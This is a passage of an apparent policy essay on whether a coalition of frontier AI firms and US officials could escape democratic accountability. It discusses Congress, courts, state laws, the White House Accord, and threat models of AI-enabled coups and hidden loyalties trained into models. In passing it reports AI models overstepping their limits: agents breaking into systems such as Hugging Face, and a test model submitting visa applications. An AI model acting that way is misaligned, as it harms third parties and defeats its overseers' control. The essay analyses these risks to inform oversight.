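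Supporters of a rescue could say that a crash might spread to banks and pension funds, and that the military would lose suppliers during a race with China. The second argument is weak if only one firm fails, because other frontier firms would take its place. David Sacks gave this reason for ruling out a bailout in November 2025, after OpenAI's finance chief had suggested a federal guarantee for data center loans and then said the company was not seeking one. But a collapse in investment would hit all the frontier firms at once, and the government could not then rely on the others to replace a failed one.

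Even then, it would not have to save the companies. Data centers and trained models survive a bankruptcy, and a new owner can run them, as Lockheed did with the Fort Worth plant. The researchers would be harder to keep together.

Public ownership is a possible compromise, since taxpayers who cover the losses should share in any recovery. Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, objects from the right that government stakes would concentrate more power in Washington. Like the proposed 5% fund, a stake would also give the government a financial reason to keep placing orders.

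A promise never to bail out AI companies also might not cover the most likely kind of rescue. Kurth said that General Dynamics lost so much on its Convair 880 airliner that it needed the F-111 contract to escape bankruptcy. Officials overruled their own evaluators to give the company that contract, and because the help came as an order for aircraft, Congress never voted on a bailout. An AI firm in trouble could likewise receive a large classified contract, and the public might never recognize it as a rescue.

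### What an exit clause would have to do

An end date may not keep a program from outliving its purpose. Congress votes on defense money every year, and programs survive those votes. Expiration dates on surveillance powers have had mixed results. Congress repeatedly renewed the main law on collecting foreigners' communications. It let a power to collect phone records lapse in 2020, but the National Security Agency had already stopped using it.

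An end date would therefore work better with a test attached. When creating a joint AI effort, Congress could specify its purpose and what would count as success or failure, such as a particular lead over Chinese models on agreed measurements. People with no stake in the program would take the measurements. If the condition no longer held, funding would stop unless Congress voted for a new purpose. The program could still acquire new missions, as Maven did, but its supporters would have to defend them openly.

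Congress also needs a workable alternative to the supplier when the date arrives. The contract could give the government ownership of its data and of the software connecting that data to the platform. In the invented example, owning both could cut the cost of leaving by up to $180 million and the time to recover that cost from eight years to five. The supplier would have to keep the old system running and help with the move for a fixed price, which would avoid a repeat of the A-12 lawsuit. The agency could also run part of its work on a rival system every year to check that it works as a backup.

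People who would lose from the program's end will also fight it unless they are provided for. Kurth suggested shrinking unneeded production lines gradually through smaller contracts, and he favored generous federal severance pay for workers who could not find other jobs. AI researchers can find new jobs more easily than aircraft workers in Georgia could, but the communities around a data center and the officers whose careers depend on the program may need more help.

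Timing matters as much as the wording. In May 2025, the Pentagon could have negotiated over Maven when it had about 20,000 users to retrain. By September 2026, it had five times as many, and they were using Maven every day in a war.

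## Whether AI would free the coalition from needing the public's cooperation

An exit clause helps only if the people running a program have to obey it. They may have to because the law compels them or because they need other people's work. The Cold War military needed taxpayers to fund it, young men to serve in it, officials to administer it and engineers to design its weapons. Each group could hinder the military by cooperating less. Advanced AI might do much of this work, and a coalition of AI firms and officials that no longer needed these groups would have less reason to listen to them. The most serious of the thesis's four claims is that the public could then lose its means of stopping a joint AI effort.

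### Why the Cold War state stayed limited

Friedberg's *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) examines why the Cold War did not turn the United States into the garrison state that Lasswell had described. War had usually made governments stronger. European kings who wanted bigger armies had to build tax systems, bureaucracies and professional forces, and after 1945 the United States came under similar pressure. Friedberg studied how the government got money, manpower, weapons, military research, and the output of defense-supporting industries from society between 1945 and about 1961. In each case, the main alternatives to the policy it adopted would have demanded more of society and required a more powerful central government.

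Friedberg gives most of the credit to American institutions and beliefs. The division of power between the president and Congress hindered anyone who wanted a centralized system. Americans also distrusted strong government, so calling a plan "statist" was an effective way to attack it. Some of the country's highest officials shared this distrust and restrained their own power. Friedberg also notes that some opponents of big government were protecting their own interests, and that many southern Democrats who wanted a weaker Washington were racists.

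Other historians think the resistance largely failed. The Claremont Review of Books contrasts Friedberg's book with the common academic view that the United States did create a garrison state, and cites Michael Hogan's *A Cross of Iron* as an influential example of that view. Friedberg accepts that the government grew a great deal, but argues that it grew much less than many influential people had thought necessary for the country's survival.

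The political scientist Stephen Krasner suggested another explanation, which matters more for AI. Nuclear weapons, he argued, allowed even a weak government to have the world's most formidable military. On this view, the government left Americans alone because it had a technology that replaced many of them. Friedberg replied that nuclear weapons did not determine the choice of strategy. Other strategies that would have required a far stronger state had powerful supporters, and the Soviet Union responded very differently to the same weapons.

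If Krasner is right, AI might also let the government ask less of people, which would give them fewer chances to refuse, even though being asked for less sounds good for liberty. If Friedberg is right, AI removes less of the protection, because Congress's powers and voters' suspicions would remain.

Thorpe emphasizes that for most of American history, conscription and higher taxes made war a burden on the public, which limited how much of it presidents could wage. President Nixon ended the draft in 1973. Later presidents relied more on private contractors and drones, and borrowing let the government fight without raising taxes. According to Thorpe, 10% of Americans were on active duty at the end of the Second World War, while less than 1% served in Afghanistan or Iraq after September 11, 2001. The burden now falls mainly on volunteers, future taxpayers and people in the countries where the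 wars take place.

Thorpe thinks this distance has made Americans more willing to go to war and has given presidents more freedom to start one. The fall in military service is well documented, but its political effect is harder to establish. The draft did not keep the country out of Korea or Vietnam. When President Obama intensified airstrikes in Iraq and Syria without approval from Congress, 75% of Americans supported airstrikes in Syria, so he may have had public support as well as public inattention. Still, the draft gave millions of families a personal reason to ask whether a war was worth fighting, and the government stopped relying on most of those families long before it had capable AI.

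### What people could still refuse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that elections are only the most visible reason governments respond to their citizens. Governments also need people to work, pay taxes, join the security forces and mostly obey the law without coercion. AI could weaken all of these pressures without anyone planning it, because each agency would have ordinary reasons to adopt AI, such as saving money or keeping up with a foreign rival.

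Their paper is mostly an argument about the future. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps improving without interruption. The table separates what has already weakened each group from what would still have to happen.

| Group | How it can resist | What has already weakened it | What remains a forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
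| Taxpayers | Vote against taxes or comply less willingly | Government borrowing | AI companies produce most taxable income |
| Soldiers | Decline to enlist or refuse an order | Drones and targeting software | Machines fight and police with few people |
| Officials | Delay, object, leak or resign | Some early use of AI in office work | AI runs most programs |
| Engineers | Refuse a project, quit or speak out | Layoffs and willing rival firms | AI does most AI research |

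Taxpayers are probably the furthest from losing their importance. Individual income and payroll taxes supply more than 80% of federal revenue, and in late 2026 the frontier AI firms still depended on investors. But if AI eventually did most of the work in the economy, the government would have to get most of its money from the companies that owned the AI.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this with oil states, which can fund themselves from oil and so depend less on their citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should tax AI use now, before they lose their incentive to look after people. The paper overstates the case by describing most people in states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. Norway is an oil-rich country and a healthy democracy, but it was already a democracy before it found oil. The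 United States would likewise have long-established democratic institutions when AI money arrived.

Taxing AI companies and sharing out the proceeds would protect people's incomes, but it could make citizens depend on the state for income, where the state now depends on them for taxes. Voters who lived on these payments and paid no taxes couldn't threaten to withhold any, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that the state would have economic leverage over its citizens. The proposed public fund holding 5% of leading AI companies is an early, small example of this dilemma.

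Congress would still have the legal power to decide how the government spends its money, no matter where the money came from, but members might become reluctant to use that power. If a few firms supplied half of federal revenue, Congress might depend on them as a small county depends on its missile plant.

### Fewer people to give the order to

According to Kulveit and colleagues, when a government orders its forces to act against the public, they may refuse, overthrow the government, or let someone else overthrow it. A small group that wants to seize power normally has to persuade many soldiers and officials to help, or at least to stand aside. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about what happens if AI removes this need for human cooperation.

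The number of people an illegal operation needs matters because any one of them might object. If each participant independently has a small chance of exposing the operation, exposure becomes more likely as the number of participants grows.

| People needed | Chance of exposure if each has a 0.1% chance of speaking out | Chance of exposure if each has a 1% chance of speaking out |
| --- | --- | --- |
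| 2,000 | 86% | Almost 100% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% |
| 20 | 2% | 18% |

Army exercises with Maven cut the number of people doing targeting by about this much, from more than 2,000 to about 20. The exercises involved nothing illegal and covered only targeting, but they are evidence that software can already remove most of the people from an important military task.

Real people don't decide independently. One person's refusal may encourage others, which helps large groups resist. Leaders can also choose 20 loyal people much more easily than 2,000, so a small team's risk of exposure may be lower than the table's estimate. But each member of a small team probably understands more of the operation and can't easily claim to have known nothing.

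Fighting and policing still take large numbers of people. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that current models like Gemini are too large and slow to run inside a drone. But models could help a government choose whom to arrest long before machines could make the arrests. Legal experts quoted in the same article say agencies can lawfully buy people's data from commercial brokers and have AI combine it, which in practice would amount to mass surveillance. In the past, reading everyone's records required a very large staff.

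Officials also restrain governments in less dramatic ways, by interpreting rules, asking for orders in writing and sometimes delaying a bad instruction until someone reconsiders it. Kulveit and colleagues note that leaders may prefer AI because it does not build its own power base or challenge authority from personal conviction. A model's willingness to refuse depends on how its maker trained it and what the customer negotiated, while an official may hold personal convictions regardless of the employment contract.

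Google's agreement with the Pentagon already requires the company to adjust or remove any technical safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful, according to Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI. OpenAI's agreement seemed to have no such provision, he told Nolan, though OpenAI had published only a small portion of it. The request in drafts for "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI's model suggests that somebody in the negotiations had thought about the same issue.

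There are good reasons for such terms. Commercial models sometimes refuse harmless requests, and a military medic who asks about nerve gas needs an answer. But under these terms, replacing an official with a model could also remove a person who might have refused. How much is lost depends on how often officials refuse. In February 2026, agencies dropped Claude within days of the president's order, and it was a judge who later found that the government had punished Anthropic unconstitutionally.

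### What Google's staff won in 2018

Engineers have the best record of open resistance, because they had rare skills that AI companies needed and could easily find other jobs. About 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven in 2018 and at least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Executives had played down the contract as worth only $9 million, but Google was giving up much more, because it expected the work to grow to $250 million a year, according to The Intercept (2018).

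The Pentagon gave up much less. Google's algorithms supported Maven in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, and the Maven team kept using them while another company maintained them, according to Lawfare. This ended only when Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. Microsoft took on $30 million in related drone contracts in 2019, and Amazon took on $20 million in 2020, Data Center Dynamics reported. Palantir became the main contractor soon after Google withdrew and has remained so, according to CSIS.

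Google's staff could therefore stop the company from doing the work, but they could not stop it from continuing elsewhere. They may have slowed it, and they made Google cautious about defense projects for several years. In February 2025, however, Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its public principles.

### Why the 2026 protests did less

In April 2026, hundreds of Google's AI researchers asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. They wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Classified networks are not connected to the public internet, so Google could not see or limit what the military did with its models. The letter eventually collected about 1,000 signatures, a quarter of the number in 2018. Google signed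 an agreement to do the work anyway and told its staff that it "proudly" worked with the military.

Nolan describes several reasons why the staff had less influence than in 2018:

- Layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their bargaining position, and managers thought AI might replace some engineers.
- After the Maven protest, Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists and the internal social network that staff could use to organize.
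- OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so Google could argue that it was hardly alone.
- Google could also point to the legal and business risks of refusing, after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

Many employees also did not know about the deal or the letter. The DeepMind researcher said Google had never clearly told them that it was negotiating with the Pentagon. A secret project could hide such a decision from most of its staff far more thoroughly.

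Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, spent two months trying to prevent the agreement. He writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that senior managers insisted the company would not give in, and that the prominent Google scientist Jeff Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Google then quietly signed the agreement. Turner is a critic with a strong view of how others behaved, but even support for Anthropic from someone as senior as Dean did not prevent Google from accepting terms that Anthropic had refused.

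More employees left afterward, including a Google director who resigned in June over the Pentagon contracts (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on sending power through the grid more efficiently, quit in October, objecting to the company's work for the American and Israeli militaries (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, resigned the same month because he considered Google's oversight of military AI inadequate (王, 2026, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, an account of BBC interviews). Liguori said colleagues were afraid to speak. Google replied that it has safe channels for raising concerns and forbids retaliation.

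Resignations like these can embarrass a company, but they also remove the employees most likely to object to the next contract. A union would keep those employees at the company. On November 12, two British unions asked a government committee to trigger a ballot at DeepMind, where about 1,000 staff would qualify for membership, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Even if the unions win, a union of product staff in Britain would have no veto over an American defense contract.

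OpenAI's critics achieved more. After the company made its own deal with the Pentagon in February, employees objected, at least one senior person resigned and customers boycotted ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. It is impossible to say how much of this the employees achieved by themselves, because customers who could switch to another chatbot that day also put pressure on the company. A joint AI effort with no public product would have no customers to apply that pressure.

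### Employees who turned to Washington

The largest employee campaign of 2026 appealed to the government rather than opposing it. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter published in July, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies asked the United States to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later had 1,171. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

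The signers argued that no company or country could safely slow down alone, because its competitors would carry on. They did not threaten to stop working, and some of them were part of management, so the letter differed from a protest against management.

The Google protesters wanted a company to resist the government, whereas the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted the government to gain the means to restrain companies. Both campaigns assumed that one side would check the other. In a joint AI effort, employees who objected to one side's conduct would be appealing to that side's partner.

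The letter also says leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they succeed, the signers will lose influence, because the companies will need fewer researchers and a threat by 1,000 of them to quit will matter less. A few researchers would probably still have to choose goals and check results, so each of them might become more important. A group that small could also be easier to watch and reward.

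### One project instead of several

Whether the coalition would still need the public's cooperation depends partly on whether the leading labs merge. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Hadshar and Davidson, describes three ways a merger would concentrate power.

Competing labs have the skill to recognize misconduct in a frontier AI program and a commercial reason to point it out. They also compete for customers by promising that their systems serve users rather than the developer. A single project would have more resources than any of these labs and no equally capable rival to expose abuse.

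A single project could keep its best model to itself, whereas a company with competitors has to sell its best models fairly soon or lose customers. If a future model could do the work of thousands of analysts and lawyers, the project would have that help while journalists, courts and opposition politicians had only much weaker models.

A single AI project would have closer ties to the executive, because a president has limited time and can follow one project more closely than five. The project would gain access to the government's other resources, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other. With several labs, an executive who dislikes what one is doing also has to deal with the people who run the others.

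The events of 2026 only partly support this argument. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief for Anthropic when the Pentagon blacklisted it. If the companies had been merged into one project, no one outside it would have had those employees' expertise. But the two companies took over Anthropic's work. Secrecy also limits what rivals can expose, since Google's engineers can't inspect what OpenAI's model does on a classified network. Public access can also shrink without a merger, as it did when the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6.

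Hadshar and Davidson accept that a single project could come with safeguards. For example, many companies might get the right to adapt and sell its models, and the law might limit what else the project could do. They answer that these protections would be policy choices, "easier to go back on" than competition, which companies take part in to survive. That seems right as a matter of degree, but competition also depends on policy, since the government can approve a merger, block an export or give one firm all its orders.

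They conclude that a single project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they call this a very uncertain best guess. A single project would reduce racing among Western labs and might be easier to defend against spies. They also doubt that a merger is inevitable, because the government can stay involved through contracts and partnerships, as it has so far.

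### Secrecy and the few dozen insiders

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expects power to concentrate even without a merger. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he predicts that the first company to build AGI will keep it secret for some months while using it to speed up its own research. He guesses that companies usually announce a frontier capability three to nine months after they develop it. AGI would also let a company continue with fewer people than earlier secret projects such as Maven needed, so fewer people could object.

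In his scenario, a few dozen people would know enough to judge whether the system was safe. The company's leaders and selected officials from the executive branch would make the important decisions. They would hesitate to bring in outside experts because any of them could leak information.

Kokotajlo expects officials to take part, and his reason is the part of his argument that best explains how a coalition might form. If a company hides its progress from the president and an employee reveals it, the White House might see the company as a threat and shut it down. But if the company has already told the president and asked for help with security, he is likely to see the employee as a traitor. Even company leaders with bad intentions would therefore want to include him. The company gets protection, the president learns early about a powerful technology, and the employee loses the most obvious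 person to warn.

Kokotajlo cites the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding. Soviet spies still found out, so Stalin knew more about the atomic bomb than Congress did. Kokotajlo expects the same with AGI, because China has a strong incentive to spy on the labs. If he is right, secrecy would hide AGI from voters and legislators more than from the rival it was meant to stop.

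Kokotajlo used to think that openness was dangerous because it would speed up the race. He changed his mind when he concluded that the companies and countries were already racing about as hard as they could. He now wants the public to know what the best systems can do, and outside scientists to study them, without releasing the models' weights to terrorists. He admits that some bad actors would learn things sooner as a result.

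Apart from the wartime example, most of this is forecast. Companies have had strong reasons to announce their progress because they need investors and customers. OpenAI and Anthropic even disclosed the break-ins by their own models. A joint AI effort with guaranteed public money would have less need to announce anything.

Kokotajlo also thinks the insiders would most likely fail to control their AGI while believing they had succeeded. The coalition would then soon lose power, since the AI would be pursuing goals nobody had chosen. The danger of unaccountable rule by firms and officials arises if they do manage to control the AI.

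### Constitutional command or company boards

Aschenbrenner sees the same danger but draws the opposite conclusion, because he trusts the long-standing checks on government more than those on companies. In Situational Awareness, he argues that private development would be worse because it could give a chief executive enough power to overthrow the government. He writes that the special governance structures of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested". He doesn't name a lab, but OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and lost control of the company within days.

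He adds that the armed forces already have the physical power to take over the country, but no one tries to prevent this by giving nuclear weapons to several private companies.

This is persuasive as a comparison of two existing institutions. A company board is small, its members may have little information, and employees and investors can defeat it in a weekend. But the argument assumes that the constitutional checks would still work after the arrival of the technology they had to control. Many of them work only because a president needs other people. For example, an officer can stop an illegal order by refusing to carry it out if the president has nobody else to do it.

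The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest here. A bomb can destroy a city, but it can't arrest a judge, run a tax office or read a legislator's messages. A president with nuclear weapons still needs millions of people to run the government. Advanced AI might do some of their work, so it could weaken the checks on presidential power from inside the government without any change to the constitution.

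Friedberg's history gives Aschenbrenner some support, since American institutions held back the state during decades of fear. But the state needed a great deal from the public then, so the period doesn't show how those institutions would perform if it needed little. Keeping AI in private hands doesn't solve the problem either, because a chief executive, whom voters can't remove, would also need fewer people with an AI workforce.

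### Joint rule and the seizure of power

The coalition thesis differs from the fear of a coup, though writers often discuss them together. *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025), an interview with Davidson, covers military coups, private groups that build their own AI-controlled forces, and elected leaders who use AI to dismantle checks on their power. In all of these, someone takes control from others, whereas in Eisenhower's version firms and officials share control and nobody has to break the constitution.

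| | Joint rule by firms and officials | Seizure by the executive | Seizure by a firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elections and courts | Continue, with little effect on the program | The president evades or dismantles them | The firm's leaders override or manipulate them |
| Relations between firms and officials | Each needs the other | The executive commands the firms | Officials depend on the firm or obey it |
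| Likely means | Contracts, secrecy and shared plans | AI replaces officials and soldiers who would refuse | Its own armed force, or hidden loyalties in its models |
| What the public might notice | Votes that change nothing | An open constitutional crisis | Perhaps nothing until late |

Joint rule resembles what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people keep voting and may live comfortably but have little influence over important decisions. It requires much less from AI than a coup does. Classification and technical complexity might be enough for officials to avoid a difficult hearing in Congress, without robot soldiers. The evidence for this milder outcome is therefore better, while the evidence for either kind of seizure is mostly extrapolated from what current systems can do.

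Hidden loyalties are the hardest route to assess. A developer or an insider might train a model to secretly serve one person, then supply it to the government. Hadshar and Davidson think this would be easier to hide in a single project, where fewer independent experts could find it. A government could also press a firm to build in loyalty to the president.

Joint rule could turn into a seizure of power by one partner, because AI might free the partners from needing each other as well as the public. In 2026 the government could not build a frontier model by itself, and the firms had no armed force. If the executive obtained a model's weights and enough AI engineers to maintain and improve the model, it would have much less need for the firm that built it. Likewise, a firm whose models ran most of the government's systems might stop making concessions to officials. The partners would have the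 strongest reason to share power before either could do without the other.

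## Which legal and political checks could hold a joint AI effort to account

If AI makes individual soldiers, officials and engineers less necessary, democratic control will depend more on institutions that can demand answers from the people still in charge. In the United States these are mainly Congress, inspectors general, the courts and the state governments. Some of them can see much of a joint AI effort but cannot stop any of it.

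### Congress and the annual defense bill

The Constitution lets the government spend only money that Congress has appropriated, so a program that needs new money each year ends if either chamber refuses to provide it. Changing a program is harder because it takes a law, which the president can veto. Members usually write such changes into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets policy for the Pentagon. It can require reports, forbid a use of AI or set terms for contracts. Presidents rarely veto the bill, and when Trump did in December 2020, Congress overrode him.

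In 2003 Congress cut off money for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research project that aimed to find terrorists by searching huge collections of personal records, and closed the office that ran it. Reporters later found that some of the project's tools had moved to the National Security Agency under new names and with classified funding, which most of the members who had voted to end the project had little way of knowing.

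For the most sensitive programs, the defense secretary may brief only the chairs and senior minority members of a few committees. These members can't publicly discuss what they hear, and few have staff who could judge a frontier model. A coalition would therefore need to satisfy very few people.

The annual defense vote could also become a weaker check. A member of Congress who objects to one AI program has to oppose a bill that also pays soldiers. Funding that lasts several years delays the next vote on that money. For example, the budget law of July 2025 gave defense about $150 billion that the Pentagon can use until September 2029.

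Private money is the bigger problem for AI. Congress can end a program that needs an appropriation by doing nothing. But part of the Genesis Mission runs on computing credits that companies donate, and a program funded that way continues unless Congress passes a law to stop it, over a veto if necessary.

Congress will have more power to investigate from January 2027, when the Democrats take control. Senator Warren could only ask for the Pentagon's classified-network agreements, but a committee chair can subpoena them.

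### Inspectors general

Inspectors general are officials inside federal agencies who look for waste, fraud and abuse. The Pentagon's inspector general can read classified records and subpoena documents from contractors. That could make the office unusually valuable for overseeing AI. Frontier firms cannot see what the military does with their models on classified networks, but the inspector general could, at least where the military keeps records of its requests to the models.

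The office can only report its findings, however, and Congress or the department has to act on them. The defense secretary may also block an investigation that touches on intelligence or military operations if national security requires it, although Congress must then be told.

The president can remove the inspector general too. President Reagan dismissed every inspector general when he took office in 1981. Congress later tried to make such dismissals harder by requiring 30 days' notice, but in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the notice or the reasons that the law required. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful, but did not reinstate anyone.

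### Courts need someone who can sue

Unlike an inspector general, a court can order the government to stop. But it can act only when someone with a legal injury sues. Anthropic could challenge its blacklisting because the government had harmed it. If the members of a coalition are content with one another, none of them has a reason to sue.

Outsiders often can't prove that a secret program has affected them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a surveillance law by lawyers and journalists because they could not show that the government had intercepted their messages. A few months later Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked documents about the agency's collection of phone records. People could then show that it had collected theirs, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that the program went beyond what Congress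 had authorized. The courts checked the program only after somebody had broken the secrecy rules. The government can also ask a judge to exclude evidence as a state secret, which sometimes ends a case.

Lawsuits over harm can also hold AI companies to account. OpenAI faces a class action over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports the plaintiffs' argument that OpenAI cannot use the fact that its agents acted on their own as an excuse. California filed its own suit in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). Such cases can force a company to hand over internal records, which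 may matter more to the public than the damages.

Military work could protect a firm from suits like these. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. It is unclear how this applies to an AI model, because nobody can specify its behavior very precisely. If courts extended the defense to AI, a firm would gain legal protection by having officials approve its designs, and the officials would share the blame for any failure, so both would prefer that nobody investigated it.

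### What The Intercept's lawsuit could and could not obtain

Anyone may request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if an agency refuses. The law can give Congress and voters information to act on, though it does not let anyone stop a program. The Intercept sued with the help of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a group that also helped bring the class action against OpenAI. The Intercept published its account of the Pentagon's AI agreements 14 months after the companies signed them. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told the publication that this appeared to be the first time anyone had seen the extent of the collaboration in explicit terms.

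The suit produced a lot of detail about what the companies had agreed to do for the Pentagon, but very little about who was overseeing the work. The government blacked out the "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's amendment, so readers can't tell whether it provides for strong oversight or none. The government may have had good reasons, since describing how monitors catch misuse would help people evade them. A judge can read the hidden text privately and order its release, though judges seldom overrule officials on what should be classified.

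The Freedom of Information Act covers agencies and not companies, so the public cannot use it to get records that only OpenAI or Google holds. The Pentagon also structured its 2025 prototype agreements as "other transactions", which are exempt from many of the usual contracting rules. Congress gave some of the information that companies submit for these deals five years of protection from public requests, which is a long time in AI.

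A coalition could weaken this check without breaking any rule. It could classify more documents, label more information as trade secrets and keep the most revealing records on the companies' computers.

### How far state laws reach

California, New York and Illinois have laws that regulate large frontier developers directly. California's, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish their safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. From January 1, 2027, New York's law will require incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers. The Illinois law takes effect at the same time, but the independent audits it requires don't begin until 2028.

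The fines are tiny for a company like Anthropic, which at its mid-2026 rate of revenue takes in $1 million about every 11 minutes. The laws matter more because they make companies produce documents, and because the state attorney general can sue a company that publishes a false safety framework.

None of the three states can inspect a classified network. California's law lets a company black out parts of what it publishes to protect national security, although the company must describe the kind of information it removed and keep the original. A state can't direct federal operations, and a company isn't allowed to show an Illinois auditor classified records unless the auditor has a clearance and the government agrees.

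The laws still reach further into military work than this suggests, because firms currently build one model and adapt it for different customers. A state that learns how a company tested its commercial model also learns something about the version that soldiers use. That would change if a joint AI effort trained a model only for the government. The state might not know the project existed, and federal law would favor the project if the state asked about it.

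Firms and officials could also openly ask Congress to weaken these checks by overriding state laws, which it refused to do in 2025. Less visibly, a federal reporting system could in time replace California's if the state agreed. California's law lets the state accept compliance with a federal rule or guidance document on incident reports, even if the reports never go to California, provided that the federal standard is about as strict.

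### The White House Accord

Such a federal system is now being built as part of a bargain between AI firms and the president. On September 29, 2026, after the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called the accord "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as an instruction to the companies to police themselves.

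Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Reflection did not sign, and they make up half of the companies that the Pentagon named in May for its classified networks.

Each company that did sign agreed to set up "four layers" of control. The wording appears in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*:

- Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking systems "in unintended ways".
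- An internal team that makes sure these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator, with whom the company will "partner", to assess the same controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from everyone else.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House published some after meeting with the companies. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their audits.

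The order of these steps is odd, because a company is supposed to hire its auditor up to a month before it has standards for the auditor to check it against. The company also sets those standards itself, so an auditor could truthfully report that the company meets all of them even if they are weak.

#### Who chooses the auditors

The companies do, and they presumably also pay them. Two people who run or work for auditing businesses have objected to the lack of rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord's independent assessments and asks who will audit the AI auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that careful auditors need protection from rivals who undercut them by doing less. Both critics would gain from rules that shut out cheaper competitors, but the problem they describe is real, and economists have tested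 a remedy for it.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes an experiment that changed this for a random group of factories. The researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

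Testing whether an AI model will behave is much harder than measuring smoke, and few auditors know how to do it. Some of those who do may hope to work for the companies. Assigning auditors wouldn't solve the shortage, but it would remove the most obvious reason to be lenient. The accord could easily have included such a rule.

#### What happens after a breach

Duball reports that the White House did not announce any way to enforce the commitments. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. He left out the Federal Trade Commission, which has long sued companies for breaking their public promises to consumers. A promise to the president might count as a promise to consumers, so the accord may have slightly more legal force than its signers intended.

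In practice, the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump created, would respond to a breach. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its vice chairs include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, who came to the government from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael will build the system through which the laboratories warn the government about breaches, hacks and similar problems. Michael is also in charge of buying AI for the military, so the companies will be reporting their failures to one of their customers. A customer has reason to want a product that works, but a report that forced the Pentagon to withdraw a model would also disrupt Michael's own programs. Michael and the companies would therefore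 both have an interest in avoiding a withdrawal, which is the kind of shared interest that Eisenhower described.

*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman who said that a test model from Anthropic had submitted visa applications. The task force then took its first action, telling all AI companies to report and fix such behavior immediately and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". It did not name a penalty, and according to Stan, it did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting on October 15.

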